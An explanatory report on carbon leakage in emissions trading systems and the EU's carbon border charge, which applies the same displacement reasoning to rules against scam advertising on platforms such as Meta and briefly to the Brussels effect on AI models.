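The most widely used form of carbon pricing is the emissions trading system, in which companies need a permit for every tonne they emit and can buy and sell the permits. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of 64 studies, reports that 38 of these systems covered about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025.

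The most familiar cause of leakage is competition. A German steelmaker that has to buy emissions permits must raise its prices or accept lower profits. If it raises prices, builders may buy Turkish steel instead, and emissions in Turkey rise as those in Germany fall. If the cost difference lasts, the German company may build its next furnace in Turkey.

Emissions can also leak through fuel prices, even if no factory moves and no customer changes supplier. If Europe burns less coal and gas because of its carbon price, the world price of those fuels drops, and countries without a carbon price burn more of them. But if fuel producers respond to lower prices by leaving coal in the ground, little of the reduction leaks.

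The spread of technology works in the opposite direction, producing negative leakage. A carbon price gives companies a reason to develop cleaner ways of making steel, and companies elsewhere may adopt them once they are cheap enough. This can take many years, and Chen and colleagues found no study of an actual carbon market that measured the effect across borders. They do cite a small example of a similar effect within companies. Firms under the carbon markets of Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also cut emissions at plants that the rules didn't cover.

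### What the models predict

Most estimates of the leakage rate come from economic models. Researchers run a model with and without the carbon price, then compare emissions in each region. This allows a comparison that real data cannot provide, but the result depends on assumptions, such as how readily customers switch to foreign steel.

Two reviews have pooled these estimates. Chen and colleagues drew on 25 modelling studies. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates from 25 studies dated 2004 to 2012. All of those studies also modelled a border adjustment, a charge on imports that matches the carbon price domestic producers pay.

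| Review | Policies in the models | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | With and without measures against leakage | −8% | 90% | 27% |
| Branger and Quirion | Without border adjustment | 2% | 41% | 14% |
| Branger and Quirion | With border adjustment | −41% | 27% | 6% |

The newer mean is about twice the older one, perhaps because the two samples contain different kinds of model. Over a third of the studies in the newer review use models that don't represent the whole economy, and many of these models cover only electricity or one heavy industry. Chen and colleagues found that whole-economy models gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower. But earlier reviews, including Branger and Quirion's, found the opposite, so this explanation is uncertain.

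Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Branger and Quirion point out that modellers compare their results with the existing literature and can adjust their settings, so estimates may converge even if they are wrong.

Chen and colleagues used a regression to find which policy features are associated with lower leakage. One was coverage, the share of global emissions that falls under the common rule. Ten percentage points more coverage was associated with a leakage rate about 4.7 percentage points lower, so a rate of 27% would fall to about 22%. Measures against leakage, such as a border adjustment or a subsidy tied to output, were associated with a rate about 9 points lower. To get the same reduction from coverage alone, a group of countries would need about 19 points more of it. The whole EU accounts for less than 8% of global emissions.

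The effect of wider coverage varies greatly around the average, depending on which countries join. Chen and colleagues cite a model in which leakage from the EU through competition falls from 28% to 3% if China joins. The regression would predict a fall of only about 14 points, based on China's share of roughly 30% of the world's emissions. China has a larger effect because it makes so many of the energy-intensive goods that would otherwise replace European ones. Fuel exporters would be the most useful new members for reducing leakage through fuel prices.

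Less intuitively, higher carbon prices went with lower leakage in the regression. Chen and colleagues call the effect close to zero, but their coefficient is per dollar, so a price $50 higher goes with a leakage rate about 10 percentage points lower, which is not negligible. This doesn't show that governments can reduce leakage by raising the price. In many models the price results from the emissions target and how many countries take part, so the same assumptions may affect both the price and the leakage rate.

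### What happened after carbon prices came in

Studies of real companies have generally found less movement than the models predict. The table shows Chen and colleagues' pooled results from these studies.

| What might move | Evidence | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 13 estimates from 3 studies | No significant change |
| Emissions between branches of one company | 4 studies | No significant change |
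| Coal power outside regulated US states | Part of 4 studies | Small increase |
| Investment | 25 estimates from 4 studies | Significant shift to unregulated places |

These studies count things like imports or subsidiaries, so none of their results is a leakage rate. A company that opens a subsidiary in Morocco, for example, may close nothing at home. Still, companies under China's regional pilot schemes moved investment to other regions and abroad within about three years, even though the carbon price averaged only $5 a tonne.

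The evidence from Europe is mixed. Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* reports on a study that used the German central bank's confidential records of foreign investment. The study found that the EU's carbon market caused no increase in investment outside the EU for the vast majority of German multinationals. Chen and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study as evidence that investment did move, mainly in industries that are easy to relocate. Both descriptions can be right if most firms did not shift investment out of the EU but a few mobile ones did.

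The German study found a particularly small effect in energy-intensive industries, whose plants are expensive to replace. *Environmental policy and investment location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025) nevertheless found that firms with energy-intensive technology were more likely to invest outside the EU's carbon market. A large permit bill gives a steelmaker a reason to leave, but its costly furnaces give it a reason to stay. Which matters more may depend on whether it was about to build a new plant anyway.

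Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023), in *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, found a much worse outcome, with emissions in regulated industries falling in the EU but rising by more in the same industries elsewhere. If EU policy had caused the whole rise, leakage would have exceeded 100%. But their data end in 2016 and so cover much of China's industrial boom, which would have raised emissions with or without a European carbon price. Any leakage would also inflate their estimate of the fall in Europe, because they used the foreign industries as the comparison group.

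### Why past studies may have missed leakage

For most of the period these studies cover, the EU's carbon price was too low to give companies much reason to leave. In the early years it was mostly below €20 a tonne, according to Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements*. It passed €100 in early 2023. The EU also gave many permits away, particularly to industries it thought might move abroad. It based the number on a plant's capacity, so a company that closed a plant in Europe would lose that plant's free permits.

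Together, these two features made the carbon price almost irrelevant to some companies. Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the steelmaker gets free permits for 90% of it. At a carbon price of €15 per tonne, buying the remaining permits costs €3 per tonne of steel (2 × €15 × 10%). At €75 and without free permits, the cost is €150, which might well make a company move even if €3 didn't.

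Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, got round this problem by studying energy prices, which affect manufacturers in much the same way as a carbon price but have varied far more. They used data on 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. When energy became 10% more expensive for an industry in one country, its emissions fell by about 5% and the carbon embodied in its exports by about 3%. Imports hardly changed. Misch and Wingender then calculated

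**leakage rate = (fall in carbon exported + rise in carbon imported) ÷ fall in domestic emissions**

In the United States, a 10% rise in energy prices would reduce emissions by about 145 million tonnes. The carbon in the country's exports would fall by about 8 million tonnes and the carbon in its imports would rise by about 2 million, so the leakage rate is 10 ÷ 145, or 7%. The average for all countries is 25%.

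| Who raises energy prices | Leakage rate |
|---|---|
| Sweden | 33% |
| France | 31% |
| Germany | 22% |
| All 15 countries that were in the EU before 2004 | 15% |
| United States | 7% |

The European figures show why coverage matters. Business that moves from Sweden to Germany counts as leakage if Sweden acts alone, but not if all 15 countries, including Germany, adopt the same policy. The contrast also partly reflects the method, because Misch and Wingender assumed that companies everywhere respond equally to energy prices. Their country rates therefore differ only because some countries trade more, relative to their emissions, than others. They also left out the effect of cheaper fuel abroad, which would raise the rates, and may have missed some of the spread of technology, which would lower them.

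### How lead pollution moved to Mexico

Studies of pollution that harms people nearby show more directly who suffers when it moves. In 2009 the United States tightened its air-quality standard for lead, and most of the affected plants were battery recyclers. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that lead in the air dropped sharply near these plants, while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly. Mexican recycling plants increased their production relative to comparable industries.

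Tanaka and colleagues then compared babies born within two miles of the Mexican plants with babies born slightly farther away. Birth outcomes worsened near the plants relative to those farther away. A recession or a change in Mexican healthcare would probably have affected both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. If some lead also reached the more distant babies, the comparison would understate the harm.

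This is unusually good evidence of displacement because it connects the American rule to the shipment of batteries and then to the people harmed in Mexico. Tanaka and colleagues note that earlier research had found little evidence that rich countries' environmental rules move pollution to poor ones. Battery recycling may have been easy to move because batteries are simple to transport and Mexico already had plants that could process them.

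### Charging for carbon at the border

A border adjustment tries to prevent leakage by removing the cost advantage of goods from places where carbon is cheap. In the EU's version, an importer pays the EU carbon price on the emissions from making the goods, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. In the first quarter of 2026, the EU price was €75.36 a tonne, according to S&P Global. If producing a tonne of steel emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide in a country with a carbon price of €10, the full charge would be

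**2 × (€75.36 − €10) = €130.72 per tonne of steel**

*A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) explains that the EU designed its carbon border charge to replace free emissions permits. While European producers still receive some free permits, importers get a matching reduction, so they initially pay far less than the full charge.

Border adjustment reduced leakage in every like-for-like comparison that Branger and Quirion examined, by about 6 percentage points when everything else stayed constant. It can't eliminate leakage, because it does nothing about cheaper fuel abroad. A charge on imports alone doesn't help European companies that compete with cheaper producers in other markets. Border adjustment also shifts part of the cost of climate policy to the exporting countries. The few studies in their sample that estimated the effect on global economic welfare found a decrease, though they didn't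 count the benefits of a more stable climate.

The EU's charge has applied since 1 January 2026 to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Since April, only authorised importers may bring these goods in, according to *EU CBAM*, a guide by the law firm CMS. They will start buying the certificates they need for 2026 in February 2027 (European Commission, *First CBAM certificate price is now available*, 2026). As of early December 2026, importers owe money but have not paid any, and it is too soon to tell whether the charge has reduced leakage.

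Importers did change the timing of their purchases. EU imports of iron and steel were 65% above the usual December level in December 2025 and 27% below the usual January level a month later. Silva (2026), in *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*, quotes Alwyn Hopkins of the consultancy EY, who thinks companies hurried to import steel before the charge applied and says tariffs and other limits on steel imports may also have contributed. If he is right about the charge, this is displacement in time, and comparing only December with January would greatly overestimate the charge's lasting effect.

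Exporters can also reduce the carbon charge they owe without reducing emissions. A company with one clean steelworks and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The Council of the EU (2026) has called this a risk. Production further along the supply chain can also move abroad. The European Commission gave the example of a Polish washing-machine factory that moves just outside the EU because the charge makes metal more expensive in the EU. The finished machines could then enter the EU without a carbon charge.

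Campolmi and colleagues estimated how much these gaps matter. In their model, raising the EU's carbon price from $15 to $105 reduces global emissions by 0.85% without a border adjustment. Adding the EU's border adjustment, which covers only a few industries, increases the reduction to 0.87%. If the adjustment covered every industry and every exporter reported its emissions truthfully, the reduction would be 1.43%.

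On 1 December 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). The charge would apply to 417 more products from 2028, raising the annual value of the imports it covers from about €111 billion to €265 billion (Silva, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*, 2026). Both institutions still have to adopt the agreement formally. The Centre for European Reform's *Where extending the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism does and does not make sense* warns that extending the charge to finished goods could turn a measure against leakage into protection for European industry.

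India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed its carbon border charge unilaterally, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Das reports in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* that small Indian steel exporters face extra costs and weaker demand from Europe.

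A border charge can also encourage other governments to price carbon themselves. A country that taxes its own steelmakers' carbon keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU, and one that links its carbon market to the EU's may avoid the charge altogether. Britain and the EU have agreed to link their carbon markets and exempt each other's goods from their border charges. *UK Steel urges government to reverse early CBAM exemption for EU steel* (Haas, 2026) reports that the British steel industry is unhappy that Britain will exempt European steel a year before British steel exports get the same treatment.

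### What carries over to fraud

The competition channel has no exact counterpart when a country blocks scam ads. If a German steelworks loses business, its customers still want steel and buy it from a foreign producer. But people in Taiwan don't look for a foreign scam when a rule blocks one on Facebook, so the scammers have to look for other victims. Raids on scam compounds are more like carbon pricing, because a gang can move its workplace across a border and go on defrauding the same people. Seizures of phishing kits and other criminal tools are also more like carbon pricing, because the customers look for another supplier.

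Fraud is usually much cheaper to move than heavy industry. A steelmaker may need years to build a plant abroad, whereas Meta's software can shift an advertising budget to another country immediately. Electricity is a closer comparison, because power lines already connect regions with different rules. When carbon pricing makes power more expensive in one American state, utilities can import it from a neighboring one. Chen and colleagues cite a model that puts leakage from California's carbon market at 45%, well above the average in either review. Leakage rates for factories therefore probably understate the leakage of scam ads. They may be a better guide when a scammer has to pay to set up in a new country.

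The benefits of wider coverage may also come less gradually than for carbon. In the earlier advertising example, a scammer splits $900 of ad spending equally among three countries. Each ad dollar costs victims $5 in the first country and $3 in the others, and any blocked spending moves to the countries still open.

| Countries that block the ads | Fall in losses there | Rise elsewhere | Leakage rate | Losses worldwide |
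|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | $3,300 |
| First | $1,500 | $900 | 60% | $2,700 |
| First and second | $2,400 | $1,800 | 75% | $2,700 |
| All three | $3,300 | $0 | 0% | $0 |

The second country's rule protects its own residents but doesn't reduce worldwide losses, because the ad money shifts to the third country and causes equal losses there. Carbon models rarely give this result, since foreign steelmakers' costs rise as they expand. Fraud would behave more like carbon if scammers began to run out of promising victims. If the third country's losses dropped to $2 per ad dollar as ads increased there, the leakage rate with two countries blocking would be 38%. Wider coverage should still help eventually, but there is no reason to expect the 4.7-point reduction from the carbon models.

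Governments have a better reason to join a common rule against fraud than to join a common carbon price. A country without a carbon price may gain jobs and tax revenue when a steelworks moves there, whereas displaced scam ads mostly bring a country more victims. Fraud is also illegal everywhere, so no government needs persuading that it is wrong, although officials who profit from scam compounds may protect them anyway. Coalitions against fraud may therefore be easier to expand among the countries where victims live than among those where scammers work.

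Leakage is harder to measure when the activity is illegal. Steelmakers report their output and customs officers record imports, which is how Tanaka and colleagues could follow batteries into Mexico. Scammers don't report which countries they move to. Carbon models have much better data, yet their estimates of leakage rates range from −8% to 90%, so a precise figure for fraud is unlikely any time soon.

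A leakage rate is also easier to interpret for carbon than for fraud. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a company emits it, so a rate of 27% in tonnes means 27% of the benefit is lost. Fraud is more like lead, whose effects depend on who is exposed. Recycling the same number of lead batteries can do more harm at a plant with worse filters or more neighbours, just as the theft of $1,000 does more harm to someone with few savings.

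Cheaper fuel may have a loose parallel in the markets where scammers buy stolen data and hire trained staff. If a large country made fraud less profitable, demand for both would fall, and scammers elsewhere could get them for less. This would hardly apply to AI models, whose price doesn't depend much on how many scammers use them. The spread of clean technology has a more promising parallel in fraud detection. If platforms train filters on Taiwan's fraud patterns and use them in every country, people elsewhere benefit too.

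European factories stayed put while carbon permits were cheap or free. Similarly, a weak fraud rule may displace little fraud, but that isn't reassuring about a stricter one. A stricter rule could reduce fraud at home much more while also displacing more of it, and regulators couldn't tell how much more from evidence on the weak rule.

The EU's exemption for small importers would be a bad model for rules against fraud. In 2025 the EU agreed to simplify its carbon border charge, mainly by exempting companies that import small quantities, and the charge still covers 99% of the emissions, according to the European Parliament's *CBAM*. The exemption works because a few large importers account for most of the carbon. Scammers often use small, new advertising accounts, so a similar exemption from advertiser verification could leave out the accounts that most need checking.

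Border adjustment doesn't transfer directly to fraud. It works for steel because steel passes through customs, where officials can charge the importer. A scam ad that moves from Taiwan to Brazil never comes back to Taiwan as an import, so Taiwan has nothing to tax. The nearest counterpart would be for Taiwan to set a condition on the platform, which wants to keep doing business in Taiwan and controls what it shows in Brazil.

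## Rules a single jurisdiction can write to limit displacement

Taiwan's verification rule applies only to ads shown to people in Taiwan, so a blocked advertiser can spend the same money on ads elsewhere. A government acting alone can base a duty on something other than the user's location, such as fraud against its residents or a platform's conduct in every country. A duty with a wider reach should displace less harm, but it also affects more people who had no say in it.

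The advertiser's location is a poor basis for deciding whether a rule applies, because Meta doesn't check the locations that advertisers enter. An advertiser could evade a rule that covered only foreign advertisers by entering a false address. China could enforce a location-based rule more effectively by licensing the agencies that resell Meta's ad space to Chinese companies, but people abroad would get most of the benefit.

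The table applies five rule designs to the earlier advertising example, in which a scammer splits $900 of ad spending equally among three countries. Victims lose $5 per ad dollar in the first country, which adopts the rule, and $3 in each of the other two.

| Design | What triggers the duty | Leakage rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification for ads shown locally | Users' location | 60% |
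| Closing an offender's account everywhere | Fraud against local users | −120% if the scammer gives up, 54% if a new account costs $30 |
| Worldwide verification as a condition of market access | The platform's conduct anywhere | −120% if the scammer can't pass the check |
| Liability for victims' losses | Local victims' losses | 60% if the platform removes the ad locally, −120% if it removes it everywhere and the scammer gives up |
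| Reporting where blocked money went | A local block | 60%, unless someone acts on the report |

### Verifying advertisers whose ads appear locally

The EU is close to adopting a narrow form of verification as part of its Payment Services Regulation. In the text that the Council of the EU published in April 2026, very large platforms and search engines must ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for an authorisation number or similar proof, and refuse the ad if they don't get it. They must also use "best efforts" to check the information, as long as automated tools can do so proportionately.

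A scammer could copy a real broker's number from a public register or claim to act on the broker's behalf, so the rule's effect will depend largely on whether the tools compare the licence holder with whoever is paying for the ad. The platform also has to recognise that an ad is selling a financial service, which may be hard when a faked minister is promoting a "government programme". The rule doesn't cover dating scams or fake shops, so scammers could switch to those without leaving Europe.

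American proposals are at an earlier stage. The SCAM Act, which two senators introduced in February 2026, would make social media companies take "reasonable steps" to verify advertisers, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general would enforce it. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. The FTC is also considering a rule on platforms and impersonation scams, but has only issued an advance notice, the stage before a draft rule (MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026)).

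*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) reports that campaigners are also promoting the SAFE Platforms Act, a model bill for individual states. State laws could push fraud from one state to another, as national laws can between countries, because advertisers can target a single state as easily as a country. If California required advertiser verification and Nevada didn't, the ad system could shift scammers' ad spending to Nevada.

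Local verification raises few objections about reach beyond the border, because a government regulates only what people on its own territory see. Foreign advertisers have to comply, just as foreign exporters of food or toys do. For an honest advertiser, the burden is mostly submitting documents, which matters more to a bakery that spends $50 on ads than to a car company. Industry registers may reduce that burden for established firms. Google is working with the American Bankers Association to verify financial institutions and expects to introduce the scheme in early 2027, according to MediaPost's *Google Updates Financial Ad-Verification Process* (2026).

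### What Meta's 90% target could miss

Meta is extending advertiser verification beyond the countries that require it. In March 2026 Meta said it wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. Verification would cover the highest-risk categories and leave out low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop". When asked why the target wasn't 100%, Meta told The Record that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

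A platform can verify the advertisers who provide most of its revenue and still leave most of its advertisers unchecked. Suppose it earns $1 million, with ten large companies paying $90,000 each and 1,000 small accounts paying $100 each. Verifying the ten companies would cover 90% of revenue but only about 1% of advertisers. Scammers tend to use small accounts, so they are likely to be among the other 99%.

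The target also leaves out a tenth of Meta's revenue, or about $20 billion, since revenue topped $200 billion in 2025. That is more than the $16 billion Meta internally projected it would earn in 2024 from ads for scams and banned goods, so in principle it could meet the target without verifying a single scammer. That is unlikely if Meta does start with the riskiest categories, but a scammer who can pass for a low-risk business such as an ice cream shop would still avoid the check. The share of user-reported scam ads that come from unverified accounts would be a more informative target.

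Meta also says that whether an advertiser has to verify depends partly on where the ads will appear. As long as that is true, some scammers who can't advertise in Taiwan will still be able to advertise elsewhere, even if the company reaches 90%.

### Whether an EU remedy would move scams elsewhere

The EU may soon require much more of Meta. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, about millions of scam ads that Europeans saw billions of times. It found that Meta had not properly assessed known scam tactics, including AI-generated public figures who appear to have made money from an investment. It also found that Meta had no adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, often automatically, and that users lacked good tools for reporting the ads.

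Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year and already used advertiser verification and other measures. Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision.

The maximum fine under the DSA, 6% of turnover, would be about $12 billion for Meta. Meta's estimates imply that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost a similar amount in the first year, with about $2 billion to introduce it and up to $9.6 billion in lost revenue (4.8% of $200 billion). But the revenue loss would recur every year, and the Commission may set a much smaller fine because it has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Verifying advertisers only in the EU would cost Meta far less, and the Commission would have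 difficulty requiring verification elsewhere because the DSA covers services offered to people in the EU.

An EU-only check would probably move some scam ads to other countries. It would prevent shifts between member states, such as from Ireland to Portugal, and might stop campaigns that target only Greeks or Finns. But a campaign that also runs in Britain or India could move its whole budget there. If, to use invented numbers, 60% of the blocked money moved outside the EU and each euro spent on ads there did two-thirds as much harm as in the EU, the leakage rate would be 40%. Only Meta has the data to estimate the actual share that would move.

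Because the EU is larger, more money would move than after Taiwan's rule, which could raise ad prices elsewhere and so reduce leakage. But even at the same leakage rate, the extra harm in other countries would be larger. It might at least be large enough to show up in their fraud statistics.

Some of the Commission's other suggestions would displace less fraud to other countries. If Meta gets better at detecting fake accounts and closes them, those accounts can no longer advertise in Brazil as well as Germany. The Commission also suggests that Meta and banks exchange warnings about suspicious content, so a report from an Irish bank could protect people in India.

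A remedy that applied only to Meta could also move scam ads to other platforms within Europe. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the Commission to investigate TikTok and Google too, because consumer groups in its network found financial scams on all three (BEUC, *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*). Britain may avoid some of this displacement if it applies one set of rules to many platforms. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, proposed measures against scam advertising in July 2026 (Lipson 2026, *Big Tech must tackle scam ads or face fines*).

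### Closing an offender's account everywhere

Taiwan can hardly expect Meta to ban an advertiser in Brazil for not submitting an identity document, but a government could require a platform that catches someone defrauding local users to close the offender's accounts in every country. The ad system would then have no campaign left to shift the money to.

The DSA contains a weaker version of this duty. Platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period, but the law doesn't explicitly require the suspension to apply outside the EU. A national law could add that requirement for fraud.

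How well this works depends on what a replacement account costs. In the example, suppose the scammer loses the account, pays *F* dollars for another and avoids the country that caught the first one. The remaining money goes into ads in the other two countries, where it causes $3 of losses per dollar. Losses there were $1,800 before, so

**leakage rate = (3 × (900 − *F*) − 1,800) ÷ 1,500**

If a replacement account costs $30, the most Horwitz paid to rent one, the leakage rate is 54%, only slightly below the 60% under local verification. At $300 the rate falls to zero, and above $600 the scammer no longer earns back the budget, so has no reason to continue. Closing accounts everywhere is therefore most useful when the platform can also use identity documents or payment details to recognise the same person behind a new account.

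Mistakes would also hurt honest advertisers more. If the 95% certainty that Meta requires before a ban is accurate, one in 20 advertisers right at the threshold is innocent. Under a worldwide rule, if the software mistook a furniture exporter for a scammer in Denmark, the exporter would lose its customers in Canada too. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would reduce the damage, but scammers would also appeal.

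Courts have disagreed about orders with worldwide effect. In *Google v. Equustek*, Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google in 2017 to remove a company's websites from its search results everywhere, because removing them only from the Canadian version had not stopped the company's unlawful sales. A federal court in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. In a defamation case against Facebook, the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that EU law doesn't prevent national courts from ordering worldwide removal, as long as they respect international law.

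The usual objection to such orders is that one country may forbid what another permits. This objection is weaker for fraud, which is illegal everywhere, than for defamation. It would still apply if a country defined fraud broadly enough to cover, for example, all advertising for cryptocurrency. The duty would be easier to defend if it applied only to conduct that is also a crime wherever the platform closes the account.

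### Market access in exchange for a worldwide standard

A country could let a platform sell advertising there only if the platform verifies advertisers everywhere, which would be the nearest equivalent of a border adjustment. This would remove the main cause of displacement, because a scammer who couldn't pass the check in Taiwan couldn't pass it in Brazil either.

Neither Taiwan's law nor the EU's payments reform holds platforms responsible for fraud abroad, but other fields offer precedents for this kind of rule. Under Britain's Bribery Act, a company that does any part of its business in Britain commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe anywhere in the world to win it business. The company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar law on advertising could hold a platform responsible for failing to prevent fraud in any country,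 unless it had checked its advertisers properly.

A demand for worldwide verification works only if the jurisdiction's market is worth more to the platform than compliance would cost. Complying could cost Meta up to $9.6 billion a year in lost revenue, about five times what it earned from ads in Taiwan, so Meta would do better to leave Taiwan. Europe, including countries outside the EU, brings in more than a fifth of Meta's revenue, or over $40 billion a year, so the EU could make the demand credibly.

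Even Taiwan might manage a milder version by charging Meta whatever it earns abroad from advertisers Taiwan has blocked. If Taiwan's rule blocked $99 million of ads a year and Meta recouped $70 million of that in other countries, the charge would be $70 million. Meta would then have no financial reason to let its ad system shift the spending to other countries. But unless the charge applied only to advertisers who turned out to be fraudulent, Meta might respond by blocking everyone covered by Taiwan's block worldwide, including legitimate advertisers such as a bakery in Taichung.

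Worldwide verification would burden honest people in countries that never chose it. A market trader in Kenya might need a document that is easy to get in Germany but hard to get in Kenya. If Brussels required identity checks for ads that Kenyans see, it would also set a precedent for governments that want to know who is paying for ads that criticise them. Other governments could call the rule an intrusion on their sovereignty or a barrier to trade, as India has done with the EU's carbon charge.

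### Making platforms pay for victims' losses

A government can also let platforms decide how to prevent scams and make them pay when people lose money. Taiwan does this when a platform fails to act on a scam ad within 24 hours of a notice. The EU's Payment Services Regulation would let banks recover money from platforms, but only in limited circumstances.

The regulation is nearly law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, which happens 20 days after publication (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, 2026), so banks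 probably can't use the new right before late 2028.

The negotiators considered broader liability for technology companies but kept only the banks' right to claim from hosting services, according to Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes a platform as liable if it fails to remove fraudulent content it has been told about. The legal text is slightly broader, because a platform can also lose its protection if it knew of facts from which a diligent company would have recognised the fraud. However, platforms have no general duty under the text to monitor what they host.

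When scammers run many versions of an ad for a few hours each, a version may have stopped running by the time a victim complains to a bank and the bank notifies Meta. Banks would then have to argue that earlier notices about similar ads should have alerted Meta to this one, and courts would have to decide how similar the ads must be.

The larger gap is that a bank can claim from a platform only what the regulation obliged it to refund. The new refund right covers scammers who pose as the victim's own bank, but The Portugal Brief points out that it doesn't cover someone who poses as an investment adviser. If a German sees the faked Pistorius ad and transfers €20,000 to a bogus broker, the bank usually doesn't have to refund the victim under this rule, so it has no claim against Meta. If the bank had failed to monitor the payment as the regulation requires, it would have to refund the money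 and could then try to claim it from Meta.

The EU's refund right may displace less fraud than Britain's in the cases it covers. The EU article on bank impersonation makes no exception for payments to foreign accounts. Collecting the money outside the EU therefore doesn't by itself rule out a refund, so the victim's bank has a reason to check those transfers too.

Liability might also protect people in other countries. A platform that learns an ad is fraudulent would probably find it easier to delete the ad everywhere than to leave it up in Brazil, where knowingly carrying a fraud could expose the platform to lawsuits and bad publicity. The regulation itself gives the platform no direct reason to remove the ad there, because it requires payment only for certain European losses. Under local verification, the platform learns only that an advertiser hasn't submitted a document, not that the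 ad is fraudulent.

How often platforms respond to notices is in dispute. BEUC says Meta "rejected nearly 43% of ads that were flagged as illegal", apparently meaning Meta declined to act on the reports. If Meta rejected banks' notices at that rate and the ads were fraudulent, the refunds could be expensive.

Liability can also make a platform too cautious. Suppose an ad earns the platform $100 and has a 2% chance of leading to a $10,000 refund. The expected cost is $200, so the platform would refuse the ad even though it is 98% likely to be honest. The EU's version reduces this risk by holding a platform liable only if it knew about the fraud, but a company could still flag a competitor's ads and hope the platform removes them to be safe.

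Banks and free-market critics object to the rule for opposite reasons. In *FBF's Response to the EU's Proposed Payment Services Regulation*, the French Banking Federation regrets that banks have to pay victims first and then pursue the platforms. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, complained in *Shared Liability* that an earlier draft moved responsibility to companies outside the payments industry. Neither objection concerns the rule's reach beyond the EU, which is modest because the victims and their banks are in the EU.

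### Reporting where the blocked money went

A government could require a platform to report how much blocked advertisers spend in other countries before and after the block, a figure missing from Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore. Reporting wouldn't stop advertisers from moving their spending, but it would alert regulators in the countries receiving the ads, who could then act.

Difference-in-differences could then show how much of the change the block caused. Suppose blocked advertisers had been spending $400,000 a month in Taiwan and $1 million elsewhere, and after the block they spend $1.25 million elsewhere. Over the same period, similar advertisers that the rule didn't affect increase their spending outside Taiwan from $1 million to $1.05 million. The block would have moved about $200,000 a month to other countries, or half of what the blocked advertisers had been spending in Taiwan.

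A regulator could get a more reliable estimate of displacement by having the platform block a randomly chosen half of the unverified advertisers a month before the rest. Any difference in foreign spending between the two halves during that month would be due to the block or to chance. The delay would let some scammers keep their Taiwanese audience for another month.

The result would still be a share of ad money rather than a leakage rate, because it doesn't show how much people lost. The EU's payments reform could help fill that gap. It allows banks and platforms to exchange data when they have good reason to suspect a user of fraud, and requires the largest platforms to set up channels for doing so. If banks could tell Meta which ads had led to losses, researchers could estimate the harm per ad dollar in Europe, but they would need similar data from Brazil to calculate a leakage rate.

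The DSA lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, but only to study risks in the EU. A regulator would probably need a new power to find out how much European enforcement had harmed Brazilians. Platforms could object that the figures are trade secrets or include foreign customers' private data. Monthly totals by country would avoid most of that problem and add no work for honest advertisers. The regulator would also have to audit the underlying records, given how Meta cleaned up its search results in Japan.

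### When AI providers change a model for everyone

Ad platforms can easily apply a rule in one country because their software already sorts ads by audience, but an AI model is often harder to vary by country. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires it. She argues this happens when the EU market is too valuable to leave and offering a different product elsewhere is impractical or too expensive.

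Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the cost of keeping separate versions depends partly on how early in development the versions have to diverge. A provider would normally choose a single version if

**cost of a separate local version > revenue lost elsewhere by applying the rule everywhere**

Suppose a provider would lose $20 million a year by applying a European restriction in other countries, because some customers there prefer a model without it. The provider will still apply the restriction everywhere if limiting it to Europe means training a second model for $100 million, but not if it can switch on a filter for European users for $1 million.

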